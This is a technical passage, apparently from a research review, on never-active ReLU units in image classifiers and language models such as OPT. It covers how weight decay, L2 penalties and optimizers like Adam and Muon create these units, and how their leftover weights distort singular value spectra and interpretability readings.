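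With weight decay, the silent and shrunken columns both show 40%, so nearly all the silent filters must have gone silent before about epoch 200 or already had small scales when they did. In this setup, weight decay of 0.0001 multiplies each weight by 0.9999 per step, which is equivalent to a PyTorch setting of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001. A scale of 1 needs about 69,000 steps, or 55 epochs, to fall to 0.001. The last 75 of the 325 epochs used a tenth of the learning rate and of the decay, so they contributed very little shrinkage. A filter that went silent after about epoch 200 would therefore usually have kept a scale above 0.001, making the silent column larger than the shrunken one. The early timing agrees with the early deaths that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw.

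### Regularization as a cause of silence

Only 3% of filters were silent without regularization, compared with 71% under a mild L2 penalty, so the penalty must have silenced most of them. It probably silenced filters that activate rarely, because a filter gets a loss gradient only when it activates, but the regularizer acts on it at every step.

Mehta and colleagues examined filters in the sixth layer of the CIFAR-100 network. With Adam and a weak L2 penalty, every filter had a negative offset and so was active on at most about half of its inputs, while with SGD some offsets were positive. When they raised Adam's L2 penalty from 0.00001 to 0.0001, 64% of the filters in that layer became inactive. The SGD filters hardly changed under stronger regularization. Mehta and colleagues did not determine why Adam learns more selective filters.

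A rough calculation shows why L2 regularization silences more of these filters than weight decay does. Suppose a filter with a scale of 1 activates in one batch per epoch (every 1,250 steps in this setup), producing a gradient that pushes the scale up and is 100 times as large as the penalty's. With the group's Adam settings, the activation raises the scale by about 10 learning rates, or 0.01. Under L2 regularization, the large gradient fades from Adam's running average within about 500 steps, and the penalty then shrinks the scale at nearly full speed. Over the whole epoch, the penalty lowers the scale by about 900 learning rates, or 0.9. After another epoch or so, little is left of the scale except the 0.01 that each activation adds.

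Weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so the shrinkage slows as the scale falls. The same filter loses about 12% of its scale per epoch, which balances the gain of 0.01 when the scale is around 0.08, so the filter ends up weak but still active. In a network with many rarely active filters, L2 regularization would therefore push many more of them close to inactivity than weight decay would, even with both coefficients set to 0.0001.

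Two of the group's other experiments support this account. In the first, they increased the batch from 20 to 160 images while keeping the number of steps fixed, and the share of shrunken filters on CIFAR-100 fell from 57% to 29%. A rarely active filter gets a gradient more often when each batch contains more images. This may partly explain why Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found more dead units with smaller batches, which they attribute to noise. In the second, the group switched from Adam to AMSGrad, which keeps the penalty's gradient from being scaled up, and the share fell from 47% to 13% at a similar test error.

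Yaguchi and colleagues also found that filters whose weights shrank became inactive. In the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network, the weights of 23 of the 64 filters went to zero under Adam. Throughout training, they recorded each filter's weight length and its activation rate, the share of positions where its output was above zero. Under Adam the two fell together, while under momentum SGD both settled at nonzero values. The weights started shrinking before the filters became fully inactive.

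A small norm can therefore be a cause of inactivity as well as a result. In the most direct case, a filter's scale and offset both shrink to zero, so it outputs only zeros. Weights can also shrink in filters that still activate. Mehta and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using Adamax, another variant of Adam, with a strong L2 penalty of 0.01. They found that 90% of filters had a shrunken scale but only 75% were inactive. So at least 15% of the filters had a shrunken scale but still produced some output, perhaps just a constant from a positive offset.

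This also helps explain why leaky ReLU is a weak remedy. On CIFAR-100 with Adam and an L2 penalty of 0.0001, switching to leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 reduced the share of shrunken filters only from 47% to 41%. A selective filter still gets much smaller gradients than a widely active one, and the L2 penalty still outweighs them. The two groups used very different cutoffs, which is why this result can look at odds with the moving peak in the MNIST experiment. A weight vector that ends up at 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁵ has moved a long way on a plot of lengths, but would still count as shrunken if the cutoff were 0.001.

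Later work on a different architecture also found that L2 regularization, or a similar penalty in the loss, produces more dead units than decoupled weight decay at the same strength. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues therefore use such a penalty in their method for shrinking networks. The method also deletes dead units every 1,000 steps during training. With Adam, these deletions made almost no difference to the final accuracy or the number of dead units, so few of the deleted units would have become useful again.

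Another experiment tested whether units stay dead because their weights aren't updated. It trained small networks on 10,000 MNIST images, once with only the random part of the SGD gradient and once with Gaussian noise of the same kind for every weight. The first run produced about as many dead units as ordinary SGD. The second produced far fewer, probably because the noise also moved the weights of dead units, and some of those units became active again.

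How many units regularization silences depends heavily on the network's spare capacity. In the MNIST experiments of Yaguchi and colleagues, hidden layers of 10, 50 and 100 units kept every weight vector, while layers of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units each ended up with about 290 to 300. Mehta and colleagues found that halving the width of most layers cut the share of shrunken filters on CIFAR-100 from 46% to 10%. The same seven-layer design had at most 0.2% on ImageNet, a far larger and harder image set. The 70% figures come from networks that were much too large for their task, and they don't carry over to a model trained on a harder task.

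### Directions of silent and live units

In October 2026 Xu and colleagues published an experiment that tracked the direction of weight vectors as well as their length. They trained a network with one input and 200 ReLU units on four data points, with inputs −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. They used plain gradient descent on all four points at once for 80,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.001 on every parameter, including biases. For each unit they plotted the amplitude against the direction of the pair (w, b), measured as an angle.

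The network fitted the data within a few hundred steps, while the units' directions were still widely spread. The amplitudes then fell until about step 16,000. After that, the live units gathered into two main groups with nearly identical directions, plus a faint third group whose output was almost constant. The silent units stayed scattered while their amplitudes vanished. In a repeat run without weight decay, the network again fitted the data quickly, but the live units never gathered.

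By the decay formula, about 0.03% of a silent unit's initial weights remain after 80,000 steps, and about a ten-millionth of its amplitude.

The silent units are scattered only within one quarter of the circle, because a unit in this network is silent on all four points exactly when b is negative and larger in magnitude than w. With random normal starting values, about 50 of the 200 units should begin in that quarter. This restriction on their directions is the selection effect described earlier, in a network small enough to see it directly.

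The network is tiny, and the agreement with theory is unsurprising because the theory covers exactly this setup. Xu and colleagues also trained a small transformer, but they tracked the query and key matrices of its attention layers, which have no ReLU units.

Whether a dead unit's weights keep their direction also depends on the regularizer. Weight decay shrinks a row without turning it, but an orthogonality penalty, which pushes the rows of a matrix to be perpendicular and of unit length, depends on all the rows. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) points out that such a penalty keeps rotating the weights of dead units as the live rows move, even though the loss gradient on the dead rows is zero. It suggests that this can make dead units active again, which would explain why networks with the penalty kept more of their ReLU units active when the training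 data changed over time. A dead unit's weights in such a network would reflect the live units in its layer as well as its own history.

### Weights that stay frozen

In *Synaptic Stripping*, Whitaker and Whitley (2023) plotted histograms of individual neurons' input weights after each of ten epochs. A healthy neuron's weights drifted until they were roughly centered on zero, while a dead neuron's weights were strongly skewed toward negative values after the first epoch and did not change in later epochs. They describe this negative skew as typical of the dead neurons they examined.

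The first histogram was recorded at the end of the first epoch, so it doesn't show how much of the skew was present at initialization. Some of the skew may come from the updates that killed the neuron, because in a layer whose inputs are never negative, one Adam update can decrease the weights on all active inputs together.

Their method of reviving dead neurons gives indirect evidence that these weights were still substantial. After each epoch, they deleted the most negative 10% of each dead neuron's remaining input weights. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, 1,010 of the 2,048 neurons were dead after ordinary training, compared with 3 when the deletions were used. With eight such layers, the count fell from 6,052 of 8,192 to 248. Peak accuracy barely changed in either case.

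The listed settings for these networks include no weight decay or L2 penalty, so many neurons can go silent without regularization. The networks also had no batch normalization, which may be why so many more neurons died than in the unregularized run of Mehta and colleagues. Whitaker and Whitley used a validation set to judge which neurons were dead, so some of those neurons may have activated on training images.

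For recent transformers, the closest data comes from the Muon experiments of Dewulf and colleagues, who tracked updates instead of weights. In their 340-million-parameter models, they measured the squared length of each neuron's row in the Muon update. The values had two peaks, one near the average and one near zero, and the neurons in the lower peak were dead. After some instability early in training, the distribution hardly changed. With U-NorMuon, the variant that equalizes the rows of the update, the lower peak disappeared. These peaks describe how much each neuron was learning, whereas the two peaks on MNIST describe weight length, so a dead neuron in a Muon-trained model could still have a long weight vector.

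None of these experiments compares the final weights of silent units with their initial weights, entry by entry, though this requires only a copy of the network saved before training. Under AdamW, the final weights of a unit that was silent throughout training should equal its initial weights multiplied by a single factor. The weights of a unit that learned something before it went silent would not fit this pattern.

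## Never-active units in released language models

Full-size language models also contain never-active units, and in some layers most units are never active. The clearest counts come from Meta's OPT models (2022), which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. These models use plain ReLU, so counting their never-active units doesn't require choosing an activation threshold.

### Silent units in OPT

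Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the units in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model never fired on their 20 million tokens. The text included Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, court opinions and medical abstracts. A narrow choice of text therefore can't explain why these units never fired, though some may fire on very rare patterns.

Each layer of that model has 36,864 units, each with 9,216 input weights and 9,216 output weights. In a layer where 70% of the units are silent, about 476 million weights had no effect anywhere in the sample, while the live units account for about 204 million. Anyone who analyses that layer's matrices without removing the silent units is mostly analysing weights that had no effect.

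The silent units were all in the first half of the network. In the layers with the most silent units, the live units also fired least often. Larger models generally had more silent units. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has more units than there are such patterns. As evidence, they found 5,351 units in the 66-billion-parameter model that each respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Their explanation accounts for the specialization of early units better than for the silence of surplus units, which could instead have duplicated the work of others. It is consistent with the results for the image classifiers described earlier, where extra width mostly produced more collapsed units.

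The 350-million-parameter model had no silent units. Layer normalization rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. This model applies it after each block, while the rest of the family applies it to each block's input. A single example doesn't establish that this placement is the cause, but it does show that size and activation function alone don't predict how many units are silent.

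Counts for other models are less complete. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found more dead neurons in the first layer of OPT-6.7B and of Microsoft's Phi-2 than in their later layers, and consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, barely changed the counts. The paper suggests that the counts are low in Llama, Qwen and Mistral because these models use SiLU, a smooth activation function. SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is exactly zero, so a count of exact zeros would be low even if many units contributed almost nothing.

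Training that encourages sparse activations also produces many dead units. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds an L1 penalty on the total size of the model's activations. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of units were dead, meaning they stayed at zero for one training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties raised the share further. Some of these units may fire on later steps.

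### Nearly silent units in models trained with Muon

Many newer models use gated units. A gated unit has two rows of input weights, one in the "up" matrix and one in the "gate" matrix, and its output is

h = φ(gate row · x) × (up row · x)

where φ is a smooth function such as SiLU or GELU. A third matrix, the "down" matrix, holds the output weights. If the gate value is strongly negative, φ is close to zero, and so are the output and the gradients on both input rows. SiLU of −10 is about −0.0005, so silence in these models is a matter of degree.

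The optimizer determines whether a never-active unit can recover. Under Adam, even a tiny gradient can produce a normal step, while under Muon a row with weak gradients usually gets a small update. Dewulf and colleagues measure the size of a row's update by its leverage, the row's squared length in Muon's update. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is larger than n, the leverages add up to n, so they average n/m. The input weights of a unit with little leverage hardly change, so its output stays small.

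The effect may then spread to the output weights. A unit with a small output gives its column in the down matrix a small gradient, so that column hardly changes either, and the unit has little chance to become useful enough to receive larger gradients. Dewulf and colleagues found uneven updates to the down matrix under Muon, but they offer this link as a hypothesis.

The same pattern appeared in a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses ReLU², which squares positive inputs and returns exactly zero for negative ones. Some units lost their leverage early in training and never recovered. Of the reported experiments, this one is closest to plain ReLU.

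To see whether this also happens in models trained elsewhere, the group examined Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI with GELU gates. They froze its weights and accumulated gradient momentum over 1,000 steps. They counted a unit as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its typical activation was below 5% of the median for its layer. About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 units (roughly 1%) met these criteria. Most were in the early layers, and after layer ten fewer than 0.1% of each layer's units were dead.

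Laguna-XS.2 had a much higher share in its first layer, where about 2,340 of the 8,192 units (28.6%) met the same criteria. This is the only layer with an ordinary dense block. The other layers use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks.

The group found no dead units in the small expert networks of the models it inspected. The Muon explanation predicts this, because the experts' input matrices have more columns than rows, and Muon then gives every row an update of the same length. Depth could also explain part of the absence, since the experts are in later layers, where OPT and Rnj-1 have few dead units too. But Rnj-1 has dead units in several of its early layers, while the experts in Laguna-XS.2 begin right after the first layer, so depth is probably not the whole explanation.

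The group tested four datasets, covering educational web pages, general web text, code and mathematics. In both models, at least 99.7% of the units that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four, so these units are unlikely to specialize in, say, code or mathematics.

Dewulf and colleagues describe their study of released models as preliminary. The weights were frozen, so they could not follow a unit through training, and a unit that has finished learning a stable feature can have small gradients, like a dead unit. In later layers, they found a noticeable share of units with low leverage but large activations, which is why the activation criterion matters. A unit that meets both criteria may still contribute a little to the output, so removing it is only an approximation. They did not report the size of the dead units' weights.

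### How much initial weight could remain in OPT

OPT's published training settings are enough to estimate how much of each weight's initial value survived. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate rose briefly to a peak and then fell linearly to 10% of it over 300 billion tokens, so it averaged about 0.55 times the peak.

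The 66-billion-parameter model had a peak learning rate of 0.00008 and batches of 2 million tokens, which gives 150,000 steps. With the decay formula derived earlier, and the PyTorch convention for the decay setting, the exponent is

0.1 × 0.00008 × 0.55 × 150,000 = 0.66

and e^(−0.66) is about 0.52. Roughly half of each initial weight would remain at the end of training. The same calculation for the other models that Voita and colleagues studied gives very different results. The step counts follow from the token total and the batch sizes, and they match those that *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) lists for five of the models.

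| OPT model | Peak learning rate | Steps | Estimated share of initial weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.0006 | 600,000 | 0.0000003% |
| 350M | 0.0003 | 600,000 | 0.005% |
| 1.3B | 0.0002 | 300,000 | 4% |
| 2.7B | 0.00016 | 300,000 | 7% |
| 6.7B | 0.00012 | 150,000 | 37% |
| 13B and 30B | 0.0001 | 75,000 | 66% |
| 66B | 0.00008 | 150,000 | 52% |

If these estimates are right, the problem is worst in the largest models, which have the most silent units and keep the most of those units' initial weight. In the smallest model, weight decay would have shrunk the silent units' initial weights almost to zero, although every model in the family used the same decay setting.

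The number format could have kept silent units' weights from shrinking. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of the 175-billion-parameter OPT model in FP16, a 16-bit format. Near 0.006, the standard deviation of OPT's initial weights, FP16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.000002. One decay step in the 66-billion-parameter model would change such a weight by only 0.00000005. If the training code stored updated weights only in FP16, a silent unit's weights would not have shrunk at all, even in the 125-million-parameter model, where each decay step is about five times too small. The paper describes using FP16 weights only for the largest model, so it is unclear whether the other models used them.

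### Initial values or learned ones?

If a unit was active for a while before it went silent, its weights reflect learned changes as well as their initial values. This is probably true of nearly all silent units in OPT. Biases started at zero and input weights were random, so a new unit should have been active on about half of a varied set of inputs.

How much a unit learned depends on when it stopped activating. In the 66-billion-parameter model, the learning rate took about 190 steps to reach its peak. If all of Adam's updates to an input weight pointed the same way, they could add up to 0.006, a typical initial value, after about 170 steps. If the updates kept changing direction at random, this would take several thousand steps. A unit that stopped activating within the first hundred steps would therefore mostly keep its initial input weights, while one that stopped after 20,000 steps probably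 would not.

Output weights lose their initial values sooner than input weights do. Zhang and colleagues divided the initial scale of output layers by √(2L), where L is the number of layers. In the 66-billion-parameter model, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.0005, less than a tenth of the input weights' standard deviation. Updates in a consistent direction could reach that size within about 50 steps. A never-active unit could therefore have mostly random input weights and mostly learned output weights.

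Evidence about when units die comes from other models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports that activation sparsity settled after about 1,000 steps and that dead units followed the same trend. Units also appear to have died early in the Muon experiments and in the image classifiers of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues. But a unit that died around step 1,000 could have kept most of its initial input weights or lost them, so these results do not settle which happened in OPT.

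Rare activations after a unit has gone quiet would disturb its weights less in OPT than the earlier calculation for Adam suggests. OPT used β₂ = 0.95 instead of the usual 0.999, so the average of squared gradients decays faster but also rises more when a new gradient arrives. An isolated gradient moves a weight by about 6 times the learning rate in total, instead of 32 times. In the 66-billion-parameter model, this is at most 0.0005, or 8% of a typical initial input weight. A few stray activations would leave the initial pattern recognizable, but a hundred that pushed the weights in the same direction would overwrite it.

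No published study appears to have compared the weights of never-active units in a released language model with their initial values. Developers rarely release the untrained weights needed for this comparison. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* analysed OPT checkpoints that begin at step 2,000 or later. EleutherAI's Pythia checkpoints include step 0, but the models use GELU, so their inactive units don't output exactly zero.

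One could still test part of the estimate using only the final weights. In the 66-billion-parameter model, a row of 9,216 random input weights with a standard deviation of 0.006 has a length of about 0.58, and such rows differ in length by only a percent or two. The lengths of the silent units' rows should therefore cluster tightly around 0.30 if weight decay shrank their initial values, or around 0.58 if FP16 rounding blocked the decay. A wide spread of lengths would suggest that the units learned a good deal before they fell silent.

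The smallest model would be an even clearer test of rounding, because any silent rows there should have a length of about 0.17 if rounding froze their initial values and almost zero if the decay worked as intended.

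## The effect on singular value spectra

Each row of an input weight matrix belongs to one unit, so a researcher can compare silent and live units row by row, but a singular value spectrum mixes all the rows together. Silent units can therefore hide directions that the layer learned, add strong directions that it never learned, and distort statistics calculated from the spectrum.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

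The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix with m rows and n columns as W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are directions in the space of units, and S has the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. The columns of U are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, as are the columns of V. W maps vₖ, the kth column of V, to sₖuₖ, where uₖ is the kth column of U. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix WᵀW.

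Suppose that the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that W has at least as many rows as columns. For a large matrix, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that nearly all singular values lie between

σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n)

The law also gives the shape between these edges. With c = n/m and x = s²/(mσ²), the density of x is

√((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πcx), where x₋ = (1 − √c)² and x₊ = (1 + √c)²

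*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais et al., 2026) states the Marchenko-Pastur law for any distribution with a finite fourth moment, so it covers both normal and uniform initial weights. For a layer with 2,048 units and 512 inputs, the singular values of a random weight matrix run from about 23σ to 68σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights.

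### Separating live and silent rows

Reorder the rows of W so that the live units come first, and call the live block L and the silent block D. Because WᵀW is a sum with one term wᵢwᵢᵀ per row, it splits exactly:

WᵀW = LᵀL + DᵀD

For any input direction v of length 1, the squared length of Wv is therefore the squared length of Lv plus the squared length of Dv. Only Lv affects what the network computes on its training inputs. According to *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022), Marchenko and Pastur originally studied a sum of this kind, a fixed matrix plus terms made from random vectors that could vary in length.

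Weyl's inequality limits how far the eigenvalues of one symmetric matrix can move when another is added to it. Here it gives, for every k,

sₖ(L)² + s_min(D)² ≤ sₖ(W)² ≤ sₖ(L)² + s_max(D)²

where s_min(D) and s_max(D) are the square roots of the smallest and largest eigenvalues of DᵀD. If there are fewer silent units than inputs, s_min(D) is zero. Otherwise the silent rows usually raise every singular value, including those for directions that the live units ignore. The same argument applies to output weights, with columns in place of rows.

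### A layer with half its units silent

If 1,024 units in the layer with 2,048 units and 512 inputs were silent from the start, and nothing has shrunk their weights, those weights form a 1,024 × 512 random matrix. Its singular values range from σ(32 − 22.6), about 9σ, to σ(32 + 22.6), about 55σ. By Weyl's inequality, each squared singular value of the full matrix exceeds the corresponding one for the live block by between 88σ² and 2,984σ².

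Suppose the live units learned a single direction with strength 40σ and their weights are otherwise zero. Decomposing the live block alone would give one singular value of 40σ and 511 zeros. But about 116 of the silent block's singular values are larger than 40σ.

In the full matrix, the silent rows add to the learned direction's strength and push it up to about 55.7σ, only just above the silent bulk. Random matrix theory gives a general rule for this case. With p silent rows, a learned direction of strength θ separates from the bulk only if

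θ > σ√(n + √(pn))

which is about 35σ here. When it does separate, its squared singular value is θ² + pσ²/(1 − nσ²/θ²). A learned direction weaker than 35σ gets no singular value of its own, even though the layer uses it and does not use the silent rows at all.

The singular vectors change as well. In the example, the top input direction of the full matrix is about 42 degrees away from the direction that the live units learned. Silent units account for about 71% of the squared entries in the matching direction in unit space, so someone using that vector to identify the units behind the layer's strongest direction would list mostly units that never activate.

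This matters for data-free methods that interpret singular vectors. Gentile and colleagues matched directions from attention heads to reds and winter scenes. Attention heads contain no ReLU units, so silent units can't distort those results. The same method applied to the input weights of a ReLU layer like this one would describe a direction that is 42 degrees off.

Now suppose weight decay has shrunk the silent weights to 5% of their initial size, as in the earlier AdamW example. The silent block's singular values then run from about 0.5σ to 2.7σ, and the learned direction stands far above them. Some summary statistics are still wrong, however:

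| Measure | Live block alone | Silent weights at full size | Silent weights at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 40σ | 55.7σ | 40.0σ |
| Range of the other 511 | 0 | 9σ to 55σ | 0.5σ to 2.7σ |
| Frobenius norm | 40σ | 725σ | 54σ |
| Stable rank | 1 | 169 | 1.8 |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| Error in the top input direction | 0° | 42° | under 0.1° |

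The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, so it includes the silent rows. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared singular value, and it roughly measures how many directions share the matrix's strength. Even at 5%, the silent rows nearly double it, because there are 1,024 of them, though each is tiny. A rank count with a low cutoff is the most distorted, giving 512 directions for a layer that learned one.

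### Where the noise threshold falls

Researchers usually count learned directions by comparing the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur upper edge. Placing that edge requires an estimate of the noise scale, and silent rows can raise or lower that estimate.

An analyst who calculates the edge from the initial σ and the shape of the full matrix gets 68σ. In the example with full-size silent weights, a learned direction would need a strength of about 58σ to cross that edge, so the analyst would miss the direction with strength 40σ.

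If the analyst instead uses the standard deviation of all the entries, the estimate falls to 0.71σ because half the rows are almost entirely zero. The edge drops to 48σ, and about 37 singular values exceed it, although the layer learned only one direction. The other 36 are random and exceed the edge because the law predicts the spread for 2,048 rows of equal size, while a block of 1,024 rows with the same total variance has a wider spectrum. With the silent weights at 5%, the same method puts the edge at 3.6σ and correctly finds one direction.

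Silent rows can also produce their own outlier, because units that start silent tend to have negative weights when the inputs are positive. If these weights average only −0.1σ, they add a shared component of strength 72σ to the silent block, which would appear as a singular value of about 83σ. This value is far above the bulk and would look like the most important thing the layer had learned. The negative skew that Whitaker and Whitley found in dead neurons suggests that such a component is plausible in trained networks, though they did not compute spectra.

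The earlier estimates for OPT give a rough idea of the scale. In a layer of the 66-billion-parameter model where 70% of units are silent, the silent block has about 25,800 rows and 9,216 columns. If those rows were still their initial values shrunk to 52%, the block's singular values would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Rows that learned something before they went silent would add structure that the model no longer uses.

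### What random-matrix studies of trained networks found

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) reports that most of the singular value spectrum in trained image classifiers still looks random. The main network had three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and was trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. After training, most of its singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve, with a few larger values outside it.

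The group also ran tests that depend less on the exact shape of the spectrum. In a random matrix, neighbouring singular values tend to stay a certain distance apart, and the trained matrices had the same pattern of gaps. The entries of most singular vectors were consistent with a normal distribution, as in a random matrix. Only the vectors with the largest singular values clearly deviated. The gap test gave similar results for the fully connected layers of the larger networks AlexNet and VGG.

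Later work used this picture to remove noise from networks. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, set small singular values to zero and lowered the large ones to correct for their inflation by the bulk. This improved test accuracy by up to 6% in networks trained on image sets with some wrong labels. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, used the Marchenko–Pastur edge as the cutoff, assuming that the random part of a weight matrix contains no valuable information.

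Researchers have no standard way to place the cutoff between signal and noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compared two ways of estimating the noise scale in ReLU networks. For the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, one method kept 226 of 1,024 singular values and the other 260. The two versions scored almost the same on an estimate of how well the kept directions match the underlying signal. That estimate assumes the same noise level throughout the matrix, which is false if the silent rows are random and the live rows have changed. *Diffract* (2026) takes the noise scale from a randomized copy of the matrix. If the randomization mixes entries from all the rows, it also averages silent and live weights.

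The outlier count can depend heavily on the estimator, even without silent units. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* estimates the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. With this estimate, about 31% of the singular values of a square matrix of pure noise would lie above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, or 241 of 768. The paper reports averages of 267 to 299 outliers for the four types of attention matrix in the 125-million-parameter OPT model, so most of those outliers may not be evidence of learning.

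Thamm and colleagues don't report how many of their units were silent or mention removing them, and the later methods also work on whole weight matrices. It is therefore unclear how much of the random bulk in these ReLU networks came from silent units. Thamm and colleagues trained their fully connected networks without L2 regularization, so the weights of any silent unit would not have shrunk.

In *Associative memory and dead neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2024) connect dead neurons to a weight spectrum, but in a different kind of network and to study that network's stability. Their weight matrix is symmetric and random, and it links N neurons to each other. Deleting the rows and columns of k dead neurons multiplies its expected largest singular value by √(1 − k/N), or 0.71 when half are dead. The effect is smaller in the ReLU layer above because deletion removes rows but no columns. Deleting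 half the rows of a fully random 2,048 × 512 matrix lowers the upper edge of its spectrum from 68σ to 55σ, a factor of 0.80.

### Silent units or live units that barely moved?

A random-looking bulk doesn't require silent units, because live units can also end training close to their initial weights, which is called lazy learning. Thamm and colleagues induced it by multiplying the network's output by a constant α and scaling the loss to match, so that small weight changes had large effects. At α = 5, the spectrum of the second hidden layer hardly differed from its initial shape, yet the network reached 50.4% test accuracy, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 42.3% when the group restored that layer's initial weights, so the small changes mattered even though they barely affected the spectrum.

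Transformers provide evidence that live weights can look random without any special training setup. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that the singular values of the attention-output matrices in the language model Pythia often stayed close to the Marchenko–Pastur curve. These matrices have no ReLU units, so silent units cannot explain this closeness.

Lazy learning is probably the main source of the bulk in some ReLU layers too. If only 5% of a layer's units are silent, they can't account for a bulk that contains 85% of its singular values. Silent units are a more plausible explanation in layers like those in OPT where most units never fire.

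To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could identify the silent units on probe data and decompose the live and silent blocks separately. In the 2,048-unit layer, if only the silent rows are random, the full matrix has a bulk that ends near 55σ and the live block has no such bulk. If the live rows also stayed near their initial values, the bulk ends near 68σ in the full matrix and near 55σ in the live block. Deleting 1,024 random rows from the whole matrix would be a useful control, because deleting any rows lowers the edge of the bulk.

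A copy of the initial weights W₀ would allow a more direct test. Thamm and colleagues suggest analysing the change W − W₀, because in a lazy network the initial weights hide what the network learned. Without weight decay, this removes most of the problem, since the weights of a unit that was always silent do not change. With decay, subtracting W₀ can make the distortion worse. If a silent row has shrunk to 5% of its initial value, its change is −95% of the initial row, so the subtraction puts back almost all the randomness that decay removed. Comparing each row with a rescaled copy of its initial values avoids this. The match should be exact for a unit that was always silent, while a lazy live unit should have a small remainder that reflects what it learned.

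### Why discarding the bulk is not a substitute

Researchers cannot safely avoid this question by discarding every singular value in the random-looking range. This bulk can contain live weights as well as silent ones, and experiments on networks show that the live weights can matter a great deal.

Staats and colleagues (2024) tested how removing singular values affects the language models BERT and Pythia. They sorted each matrix's singular values by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest values did the most damage. But in the matrices into and out of Pythia's feedforward units, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing some of the middle groups. Input directions with very small singular values also overlapped strongly with the main directions of variation in the layer's activations.

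They suggest that this happens because these matrices are not square. The singular values of a random matrix with more rows than columns start well above zero, so training can store information by pushing a direction's singular value below that lower edge. In their BERT experiments, removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning on a question-answering task had little effect on the model's final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply.

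These models use smooth activation functions, so exactly silent ReLU units can't explain the result. In a ReLU layer, silent rows would hide learned structure at the bottom of the spectrum as well as at the top. In the example with full-size silent weights, a direction that the live units had learned to suppress completely would still have a singular value of at least 9σ, by the lower bound in Weyl's inequality.

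Even untrained weights can be important if the unit is live. Staats and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values, and it reached 46% accuracy. They then removed small singular values from those two layers until they had cut 80% of the total, and accuracy fell to chance. The same procedure reduced a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%. The later layers of the frozen network had apparently learned to rely on fine details of the random signal. This contradicts the assumption of Berlyand and colleagues (2023) that random components are useless.

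Attention matrices give similar evidence at a larger scale. *Spectral Outliers* removed as many randomly chosen bulk singular values from LLaMA-2-7B as there were outliers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing 7,013 bulk singular values from the value matrices cut accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%, about chance. Some of this damage may come from the low noise threshold, which could have left few real outliers to distinguish from the bulk.

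Researchers who use the edge for compression have also become more cautious. Berlyand and colleagues (2026) write that removing everything below it is too coarse for modern vision transformers, and they do not claim that every direction below it is noise. In one such model, the fit was nearly perfect for one matrix, with 99.7% of its spectrum within the fitted bulk, but poor for another, with only 73% within it. They now use the fit mainly to decide how heavily to prune each layer.

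A singular value cutoff removes weak components, but these can come from active units and be useful to the network. Deleting the rows of never-active units before the decomposition removes DᵀD exactly and keeps the random-looking weights of active units, which the network may need.

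## The effect on virtual weights and other direct readings of connections

Unlike a singular value, a virtual weight depends on only two units, so silent units can't change the virtual weight between two live ones. But they add their own entries to the table of connections, and nothing in the table marks those entries as belonging to silent units.

### Connections that carry nothing

The virtual weight from unit i to a later unit j is wⱼ · vᵢ. Leaving layer normalization aside, the pre-activation of unit j is

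bⱼ + h₁(wⱼ · v₁) + h₂(wⱼ · v₂) + … + terms from the embeddings and from attention

so on any given input the connection contributes the virtual weight times hᵢ, the activation of unit i.

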